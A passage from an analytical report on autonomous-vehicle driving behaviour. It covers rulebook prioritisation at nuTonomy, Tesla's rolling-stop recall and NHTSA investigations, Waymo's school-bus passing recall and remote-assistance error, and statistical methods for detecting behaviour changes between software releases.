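| Children around an ice-cream van, 30 mph limit | Stays under 30 mph | Drives at about 30 mph | Slows to 15 mph |
| Truck blocking the lane beside a double yellow line | Waits | Goes around | Goes around once the road ahead is clear |

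A careful driver goes slower than the posted limit beside an ice-cream van but will cross the painted line to get around a truck. The standard of driving the company picks as its target affects which recordings engineers keep, what the reward penalises and what the Critic flags.

### Going around the delivery truck

The clearest public example of such a choice, which Chris Ludwick gave Bindley, is Waymos crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. He described this as a common-sense decision, a trade-off between the rule against crossing the line and the duty not to obstruct traffic.

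The two rules may not conflict here, since the truck is obstructing traffic and a car waiting behind it has arguably done nothing wrong. But the wait can be long. One regular passenger told Bindley she was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She says Waymos will now go around a car, or pass closer to it than a human driver would.

Ludwick's example leaves many details unspecified, such as how long the car waits before it crosses and how much clear road it needs to see.

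### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a formal method for deciding which rule a self-driving car should break when rules conflict, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They used the method at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In their system, a *rule* is a function that takes a possible outcome (the paths of the car and everyone around it) and returns a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority.

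If every rule has its own rank, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down to the next one only to break a tie. One of their examples, a car coming up behind an obstacle, closely resembles the case of Ludwick's truck. In the table, 1 means that a path breaks the rule.

| Path | Blockage | Clearance from the obstacle | Lane keeping | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
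| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | Third |
| D: cross the line on a longer path | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

If blockage ranks first, path A is worse than every other path. If clearance ranks second, the car takes path C, which beats D because it is shorter. If lane keeping ranks second, the car takes path B. Censi and colleagues ran both rankings on the planner for their test car, and it crossed the line when clearance ranked second and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did.

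If the truck is too wide for path B, the car can only wait or cross. It crosses if the rule against blockage ranks above the rule for lane keeping, and waits until the truck leaves if the order is reversed. A rule against collisions ranked above both would make the car wait in either case while another vehicle was coming the other way.

In a strict ranking, unlike a weighted reward, no amount of saved time makes up for breaking a higher rule. A car that ranks the blockage rule above lane keeping will therefore cross the line at once, even if the truck is about to leave. Engineers could make the blockage rule count only waits longer than, say, 30 seconds, but that threshold would then determine how patient the car seemed.

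Censi and colleagues also suggest learning the minimum clearance from recorded driving, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture while higher-ranked safety rules stay fixed. The car's behaviour could then drift even though nobody has changed the ranking. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping, and a car could pass a truck within its lane with 70 centimetres to spare. If the required clearance is 1 metre, the car crosses the line to make room. If it learns from bolder local drivers that 60 centimetres is enough, it stays in its lane.

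A ranking can also favour the company over the people in a crash. In one nuTonomy test, the planner's input showed two oncoming vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one of them in the car's own lane. The car was doing 21 mph and couldn't avoid both. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. It stayed in its own lane, where the impact would be faster, when the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than the others.

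Censi and colleagues concluded that "it should not be up to engineers" to set priorities for safety and liability, and that regulators should do so after a public debate. Their own production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Waymo has not published a ranking of such priorities for its cars.

### Tesla's rolling stop

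Tesla once chose to copy an illegal human habit and wrote down exactly how. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), in October 2020 the company sent a function called "rolling stop" to customers who were testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. It let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, provided that

- the driver had enabled the function in the profile settings;
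- the car was approaching an all-way stop and was already below 5.6 mph;
- the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was good enough, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

In January 2022 Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, and then decided to recall the 53,822 cars involved. The recall used a software update to disable the function. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

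This behaviour was a written rule, so it was not drift. Engineers had named the manoeuvre and listed the conditions for using it, which were stricter than those many human drivers apply.

However, incomplete stops continued after the update meant to remove the function. In February 2023 Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars with FSD under pressure from NHTSA, and Fortune (2023) reported that the problems included failing to come to a complete stop and driving straight from turn-only lanes. Unless the earlier update had failed, something else caused these stops. The recall came six months before Musk's livestream of the end-to-end version, so imitation of customers is not the obvious explanation. A perception error or other hand-written code could also have caused them.

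### A setting called Mad Max

By October 2025, Tesla owners could choose a more aggressive FSD profile called Mad Max. Shepardson reported in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* that some drivers on social media said the mode could exceed posted speed limits. Tesla reposted a description that said the mode weaved through traffic "at an incredible pace" and recommended it to anyone running late. NHTSA asked the company for more information.

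Fast driving in this mode isn't drift, since the mode is meant to drive fast. It is less clear how the setting works inside the car. It might raise a speed limit written into the software. Or the network might receive the chosen profile as an input and drive in a style it learned for that profile, as Apple's self-play policy did for different reward weights. In that case, Tesla would have chosen the goal, and training would have determined details such as how small a gap a car in Mad Max mode accepts.

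NHTSA considers the driver fully responsible for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic law, because FSD in customers' cars requires constant supervision. The agency can still treat the software as defective. Tesla recalled the rolling-stop feature even though it worked only if the driver had turned it on.

### The federal traffic-law investigation

Earlier that October, NHTSA had opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million Teslas and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The investigation focuses on whether FSD makes unexpected moves that leave the driver too little time to step in.

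In 19 of the reports, a car allegedly failed to stop fully at a red light, failed to stay stopped, or misread the signal. Six more, which manufacturers must file after certain crashes, describe cars that entered an intersection against a red light and crashed. Reports of cars entering oncoming lanes, crossing a double yellow line while going straight, or trying to turn the wrong way into a road number 22. Some reports fall into more than one group.

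The red-light crashes do not look much like a copied human habit. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red, which few people do. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated faults in one place suggest a misread signal or a map error, although a policy could also have learned a false cue, such as moving off when the light for the next lane turns green.

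NHTSA's summary mentions no obstacle that would explain why the Teslas crossed double yellow lines. Without such a reason, the crossings are hard to defend as common sense, even if they look like a Waymo going around a truck.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for evidence that could separate the possible causes. For every crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The fault lies in the driving policy if the car registered a red light and planned to go anyway, and in perception if it registered a green one. NHTSA also asked for every relevant software change and the reason for it, and for the miles driven with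 FSD each month, which would allow it to calculate rates from the counts.

NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February, after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026 and lists no outcome for the investigation. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD, about poor visibility. Nothing public so far establishes that any of the violations came from recordings of human drivers.

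Tesla's robotaxis have no supervising driver to hold responsible if the cars speed. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on a petition alleging that they speed past schools. The file covers about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, with no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three videos. NHTSA has not yet opened an investigation and has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

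### The careful and competent driver

The average driver is a poor safety target because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The careful and competent standard excludes them and is based on what an attentive, skilled person would do. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles for self-driving vehicles must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Recordings of driving are not labelled as careful and competent, so anyone who wants to test a car against this standard has to build a model of such a driver.

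Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, estimates when an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger would react. Waymo (2022) compared NIEON with the company's own driving system in simulated reconstructions of real crashes. Waymo's system avoided 75% of the crashes, compared with 62.5% for NIEON, and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) compares it to a crash dummy that tests behaviour instead of bodywork. ReD simulates how a driver revises their beliefs as a situation develops, handles uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an effort to minimise surprise.

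Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1% chance that an oncoming car will turn across their path. The oncoming car then edges towards the centre line, which it would do 60% of the time if it were about to turn and 2% of the time otherwise. The driver should now put the chance of a turn at

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 23\%$$

A second, equally informative movement raises it to about 90%. A driver modelled this way might lift off the accelerator after the first movement and brake hard after the second. The numbers are invented to show how a reaction can build up without a fixed reaction time.

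ReD needs no hand-written rules or human labels, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. The research behind it appeared in Nature Communications. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely ReD matches real drivers or how often Waymo's cars do better. The 2022 percentages apply only to NIEON.

Outperforming a model like this is little evidence of how cautiously or assertively a car drives. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which tests Waymo's system against NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes avoiding conflicts from responding once they have begun, and measures only the response. Suppose a cautious car enters 10 conflicts per million miles and avoids a crash in 90% of them, while an assertive car enters 20 and avoids a crash in 94%. The assertive car responds better but crashes more often, 1.2 times per million miles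 compared with 1 for the cautious car.

According to Waymo, ReD can also model a driver who anticipates and avoids trouble, and the approach could extend to everyday interactions between road users. Waymo says it currently uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. Such a test does not measure whether a car rolls through an empty intersection or fails to signal on a clear road.

### Should a fleet break the rules that people break?

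Drivers and police already treat some traffic rules as flexible, and a car that doesn't will hold people up and surprise them. The driver behind may not expect a full stop where everyone else rolls through, and may hit the car from behind. A strict car may also get stuck behind a truck until it finishes unloading. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself when it's safe, and doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street. She also said she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk.

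However, a risk that is small for one driver can cause frequent crashes across a large fleet. Suppose a rolling stop adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash, and a car makes five a day. One driver would then crash about once every 5,500 years on average, while the 53,822 cars in Tesla's recall would together have a crash about every 37 days.

The same number of human drivers with the same habit would also have a crash every 37 days between them, so the fleet's size alone does not make it worse than people. The stronger objection is that cars on the same software release share the same blind spots. Some people always stop, and others become more careful after a fright or a fine, but if the software overlooks cyclists in low sun, every car might roll towards them.

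It also matters who decides which conduct to copy. When a police officer lets a driver off for a rolling stop, the act remains illegal and the next officer can be stricter. A company that builds rolling stops into its cars makes that leniency permanent, and it benefits from the shorter trips while people outside the car bear much of the risk.

The case for copying people is good where strict obedience would leave a car stuck, as it does behind the truck. It is much weaker for rolling stops, because a full stop takes only a few seconds and legislators can change the rule if they think it pointless. Speeding falls in between. A car that keeps to the limit may obstruct faster traffic on a freeway, but there is little to gain from matching drivers who speed outside a school.

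Outsiders could at least argue about the conditions listed in Tesla's recall report, such as whether 5.6 mph was too fast or a 30 mph road too busy. Waymo has published no such list for going around trucks. If its cars learned the manoeuvre from data, a list may not exist, and the company would have to work out the conditions by measuring when its cars cross the line.

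## How a Waymo update led cars to pass stopped school buses

Manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, so Waymo had to explain why its cars had passed stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour to two parts of the software acting together.

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side, while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for the bus but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

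### A courtesy feature and a new prediction method

Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. This feature had not made cars pass school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. From then on, according to the recall report, the behaviour could arise as follows:

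1. The car stopped for the school bus, or began to.
2. The software predicted what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, was about to do.
3. Based on that prediction, it sometimes classified the car as being in the other vehicle's way.
4. To clear the way, the car drove on past the bus.

Stopping for the bus therefore put the car in the very position that the courtesy feature existed to correct.

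A change in prediction could cause this without anyone changing the feature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car moves whenever the software estimates a chance above 50% that it is blocking a priority vehicle. For a city bus trying to pull out, the old and new prediction methods both give 80%, and the car rightly moves. For a school bus loading children, the old method gives 10% and the new one 60%, so the car now moves there too. The new method might still be more accurate overall. If it cut wrong predictions from 100 in 1,000 to 50, it would pass a test of average accuracy even if many of the remaining 50 involved school buses.

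The updated software puts staying still for a school bus ahead of getting out of the way, so in the example the car would wait even at 60%. The recall report does not mention a return to the old prediction method. This suggests that the two duties were already in the wrong order before August, at least in some situations, and that the old predictions rarely or never exposed the mistake. In a rulebook like nuTonomy's, engineers would have had to write that order down, and a reviewer could have spotted the mistake.

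### From release to recall

The dates below come mainly from the recall report. The outside events come from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, from the agency's later letter to Waymo, and from *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

| Date in 2025 | At Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
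| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet | |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes its stop arm | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix | NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to send the fix out ahead of the normal release schedule | |
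| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages | |
| 20 November | | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run hours |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall | |
| 3 December | | NHTSA sends Waymo detailed questions |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems | |

Every affected car had the fix eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles. Road testing that didn't seek out school buses could easily have missed the fault.

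The recall put the defect on the public record but did not trigger any repairs, because Waymo had finished updating the cars 15 days before its Safety Board decided on the recall. The head of NHTSA's defects office had already asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a suitable fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it. Her email is published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*.

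She also asked whether Waymo would stop driving while Austin's children travel to and from school. The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused. It believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company was more cautious the following year about a fault around construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to NHTSA (2026).

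### Why it looked like impatience

Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, told Ekbatani that Waymos treated a school bus like a stop sign. A car that slows for a school bus and then drives past its stop arm looks impatient to an onlooker, but Waymo said the car moved to get out of another vehicle's way. The closest human equivalent would be a driver who misreads the situation and passes the bus out of politeness.

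This case fits the fourth answer in the test of a behaviour's origin, which is that the behaviour came from parts of the system interacting. The evidence is fairly good, because the courtesy feature was present before and after the August release, but the behaviour appeared only after the prediction method changed. Copying people who drive past school buses would not obviously explain why the behaviour began with that change, or why the fix involved the priority given to clearing the way. The comparison isn't perfect, because a release can contain many changes, and Waymo does not describe replaying the events with only the prediction method switched back.

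The recall report's main gap is its lack of detail about that method. The "Description of the cause" field is blank. Elsewhere Waymo says the method changed, but not how or why, or whether engineers wrote the new version by hand or trained it on data. Waymo also doesn't explain what the software predicted a stationary school bus would do.

In Waymo's published design, a trained network makes the predictions, so recorded traffic may have played some part. For example, the recordings might have contained many city buses that pulled away after a short stop, and the network might have learned to expect the same of school buses. That would be different from copying drivers who pass stopped school buses. Without knowing what the update changed, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether something like this happened.

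Waymo also left out how often the events occurred, what its Safety Board learned about how often human drivers pass school buses, and why testing before the release had not caught the problem. NHTSA asked for much of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked Waymo to list every relevant software change since March 2020, with the reason for each, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it asked for video alongside the car's planned path and the movements the software had predicted for other road users. Those predictions would show whether the software had predicted that the bus would pull away. Waymo's answers are not public.

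### Passes that the update cannot explain

Some Waymos had passed stopped school buses before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta, beginning in May. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district's videos went back to the first week of classes in August. Most cars didn't have the new software until weeks later. A few might have received it early, but Waymo dates the first known event from this defect to 22 September.

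The event that prompted the federal investigation may have had a different cause too. A Waymo coming out of a side street in Atlanta stopped at the right-hand side of a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* gives Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign. That would be a failure of perception, and the courtesy feature need not have been involved. The first known event in the recall report happened on the same day but is described differently. The car slowed to 5 mph, and the report does not mention it driving around the front of a bus.

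The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also obtained video of the six Atlanta cases, in which Waymos crossed a double yellow line at least three times. Waymos also cross double yellow lines to get around delivery trucks. If the software missed a bus's signals, it might treat the bus as another large vehicle blocking the lane and go around it. That could explain some of the early cases, but there is no public evidence that it does.

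The recall therefore addressed one cause of a behaviour that probably had several. Removing it could reduce the number of passes without ending them.

### More violations in Austin

Austin could check whether the fix had worked because all 519 of its school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In the memo of 20 November, the district's lawyer replied that there had been five more violations since then and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But 5 November was only the first day of the rollout, so some of the five violations may have involved cars that still had the old software.

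The later cases are harder to explain by timing. The district had counted 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo in November, and 24 by mid-January. Unless the district found older cases in its recordings, the extra five happened after every affected car had received the update.

In early December, between those two counts, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a Waymo statement that the work with the district included collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that by then Waymo was also trying to improve how its cars recognise a bus's signals, which is a separate problem from which of two duties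 comes first.

The district contrasted Waymo with human drivers, about 98% of whom do not receive a second citation after a first. That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because a single driver might meet a stopped school bus a few times a month, while Waymo's fleet meets them all over the city every school day. However, the fleet has to wait for new software to improve, which a fined driver can do by the next morning.

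Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers". He may be right. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by vehicles of all kinds, so human drivers set a low standard. Outsiders would need the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymos and other vehicles, to check his claim, and Waymo has not published its rate.

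Even if Peña is right, a careful and competent driver would never pass a school bus while children may be crossing the road.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a reason that, on the facts published so far, was unrelated to the courtesy feature. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

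Just before eight in the morning, a school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the westbound side. The Waymo sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

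Waymo's remote assistants advise the cars but do not steer them. About 70 are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. In this case, the car had behaved correctly, and better than the people around it, until an assistant gave it the wrong advice.

The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or answered in a hurry. The question also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" to either would have let the car proceed. A safer design might let the car move after a "No" only if its own camera data supported that answer, but this would be hard to apply when the car sends the question because its camera data is inconclusive.

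NHTSA had already asked Waymo, on 3 December, what part remote assistants play around school buses and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may proceed. Two days after the event on East Oltorf Street, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

The record of the Waymo's exchange with Michigan shows a cause that nobody could have guessed from video of the street alone. An onlooker that morning might reasonably have thought instead that the car had got tired of waiting and copied the cars around it.

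### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the 2025 investigation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the opening document in detail. In the document, NHTSA mentions "a large number of reported incidents" and says most happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. The document lists eight citations from the Austin district, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

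Even an effective fix could be followed by a majority of the incidents, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 36 school weeks that followed. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. Without the confidential total and the dates, nobody outside the agency and Waymo can do this calculation with real numbers.

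The recall remedy was not enough to stop Waymos passing school buses. NHTSA now wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The original defect might have survived in some situations, and other incidents might have come from missed signals or remote assistants' mistakes. Each cause would need a different correction.

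Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Several months without a citation would be a good sign in Austin, where every bus has cameras, although schools close for part of that time. It is weaker evidence elsewhere, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. For example, the first known event in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

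The query could lead NHTSA to ask for a new or wider recall. The NTSB may take longer to reach its conclusions. Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report would probably take 12 to 24 months, which would mean between early 2027 and early 2028.

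## How changes in driving behaviour are detected

According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company's field monitoring detected the school bus fault only after the August 2025 release had reached most of the fleet. Operators would rather find such changes before release.

### Testing a release before it goes out

Engineers can run the old and new releases through the same scenarios with everything else identical, so any difference in the driving comes from the software. The cheapest way is to replay a recorded log. The replay could show, for example, that the old release would have waited 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian cleared the car's path and the new one would have waited 0.4 seconds.

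Replay is less useful once the two releases have diverged, because the recorded drivers cannot react to the car and may run into it. Engineers learn to dismiss such collisions as artefacts, and may also dismiss some that would happen on the road.

Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem, but its results depend on how the simulated road users behave. Suppose the new release merges into 3-second gaps where the old one required 4 seconds. If the simulated drivers always brake promptly, both releases complete 1,000 merges without a collision, so counting collisions doesn't reveal the change. Also measuring how hard the drivers behind braked would reveal it.

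Waymo builds its Simulator and its Driver from the same foundation model. If that model overestimates how often people give way, the simulated people will give way as often as the Driver predicts, so simulated tests can hide the error. The choice of scenarios can also hide a change in driving behaviour. Logs from a release that gives way readily contain few of the half-finished merges that a more assertive release would get into.

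*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks its simulated traffic against crash records from Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and real drivers 3.00 times, so the simulated drivers were not unrealistically good at avoiding crashes overall.

Crashes that rare make testing slow. Liu and colleagues therefore have the simulated vehicles make dangerous moves far more often than people do, and correct for it afterwards:

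$$\text{estimated crash rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*N* is the number of simulated miles, and *C* is 1 if a mile contains a crash and 0 otherwise. The other vehicles' moves in that mile have probability *p* in ordinary traffic and *q* in the test. If a dangerous move is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, each crash it leads to counts as a thousandth of a crash.

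They tried this on Autoware, an open-source driving system that is well behind commercial ones, and estimated that it would crash about 1,000 times as often as a person. They also tested it in 14 set scenarios and sorted its behaviour into five bands, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. When another vehicle turned right across its path, Autoware was aggressive beforehand in 46% of cases and ultra-conservative afterwards in 62%. A single assertiveness score would have averaged out these extremes. A similar mix of behaviour may explain why some people in San Francisco found Waymos too timid while others found them too bold.

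Tests like these do not require access to a company's code. Liu and colleagues ran a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on a test track, but in only two of the scenarios, and it passed both. A regulator could repeat the scenarios with every release.

### Waymo's Critic

Once a release is on the road, Waymo relies heavily on its Critic. According to Waymo, the Critic checks the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles, for comfort as well as safety and legality. Engineers then concentrate on the most complex cases. Feedback from riders and communities also helps, but riders can probably complain more easily. A passenger who is running late will notice hesitation and can report it in the app, while a pedestrian who felt hurried by the car must first find out where to report it.

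Waymo warns that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Building both from one foundation model brings back some of that risk. In San Bruno, for example, if the foundation model failed to recognise the sign forbidding U-turns, the Critic might have recorded the U-turn as legal.

Suppose the Driver misses one such sign in 1,000 and the Critic misses one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same sign about once in 100,000 signs. But if the Critic misses 90% of the signs the Driver misses, this happens about once in 1,100 signs, or 90 times as often.

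The Critic has some advantages over the Driver. It reviews logs afterwards, so it could use what happened later in a drive to identify what the car missed. Waymo also trains Critic models specifically to evaluate driving. The company has not published how often the Critic misses faults that people catch. Waymo could measure this by having people review a random sample of the logs that the Critic did not flag.

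A new version of the Critic can also hide a change in the driving. Suppose the releases and Critics below produce these numbers of flags per 1,000 miles.

| | Old Critic | New Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 5 | 3 |
| New release | 8 | 5 |

A company that updated the driving policy and the Critic at the same time would see 5 flags before the update and 5 after. To discover the 60% rise, it would have to run the old Critic on the new release's logs.

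The onboard validation layer could provide another early warning. If it starts rejecting more of the Driver's trajectories, the Driver is probably proposing bolder ones, even if the car's visible behaviour has not changed.

### Measuring assertiveness directly

Some measures of assertiveness do not depend on a Critic's judgement, and they would show a change long before crashes did.

| Measure | How to record it | Sign of a more assertive release |
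|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap | Seconds between the two vehicles the car moves in between, for gaps it takes and gaps it refuses | It takes more of the short gaps |
| Start delay at green | Seconds until the car moves, when it is first in line and the junction is clear | Shorter delays |
| Following distance | Seconds behind the vehicle ahead at a steady speed | More short distances |
| Minimum speed at a stop sign | Lowest speed before the line | More readings above zero |
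| Distance to pedestrians | Closest approach, and how far across the person is when the car starts | Smaller distances and earlier starts |

Averages of these measures can hide changes in behaviour. Suppose one release rolls through 1% of stop signs at 3 mph and the next rolls through 5% at the same speed. Rolling stops have become five times as common, but the average minimum speed rises only from 0.03 to 0.15 mph, and the median stays at zero. Engineers should therefore compare whole distributions, especially their extremes.

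A change in traffic can also shift a measure of driving behaviour while the policy stays the same. Suppose a car takes 20% of the 4-second gaps it meets and 90% of the 8-second ones. On a quiet road with 100 of each, the average gap it takes is 7.3 seconds. In the rush hour, with 300 short gaps and 20 long ones, the average falls to 4.9 seconds. An observer who recorded only the accepted gaps would conclude that the car had become bolder. Recording the refused gaps as well would show that it still took 20% of the short gaps and 90% of the long ones.

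To compare two releases, engineers can plot the share of readings below each value for each release and find the largest gap between the two curves. If 30% of the old release's start delays were under one second and 55% of the new one's are, the curves are 25 percentage points apart at one second. Engineers can use a *permutation test* to check whether chance could explain a gap that large. They shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the readings thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. All readings from the same day or the same car should keep the same label in each shuffle, because readings from one car on one afternoon tend to be alike.

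The fairest way to compare two software releases is to run them on the same streets at the same time. Waymo sent out its school bus fix in stages over 12 days, so cars with the old and new software shared the road. The company could have compared them directly, but outsiders could not because a car's exterior does not show which release it is running.

### Published measurements of robotaxis

No published study appears to compare these measures for Waymo's cars before and after the change in style that people reported in 2025. The closest is *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025). In January 2023, the researchers filmed driverless robotaxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter 500 feet up. They compared how vehicles moved off at lights, followed one another and changed lanes in this footage and in Waymo's public dataset,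 which records driving from before 2021.

Behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range in the older dataset, which had too few short following distances and abrupt slowdowns. The cars may have become bolder by 2023, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, and the two datasets also differ in their cities, traffic and sensors. Waymo had smoothed its dataset using frames from before and after each moment, which can erase the abrupt movements the researchers were looking for.

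The helicopter equipment would be accurate enough for a before-and-after study, which would require flying over the same streets before and after a software release. Its errors in the spacing between two vehicles were typically about 1.5 metres, or roughly a tenth of a second at 30 mph, and would largely average out over many readings.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses Waymo's dataset to compare the gaps people accept when they cut in front of a robotaxi with those they accept in front of a human driver. It assumes that automated cars keep large distances and never contest a gap. The driving in the dataset predates 2021, so the results cannot show how people treat the cars now. Repeating the comparison with current recordings would show whether drivers had noticed a change in how the cars drive.

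### How many miles it takes to detect a change

If events happen independently at a steady rate and μ of them are expected, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

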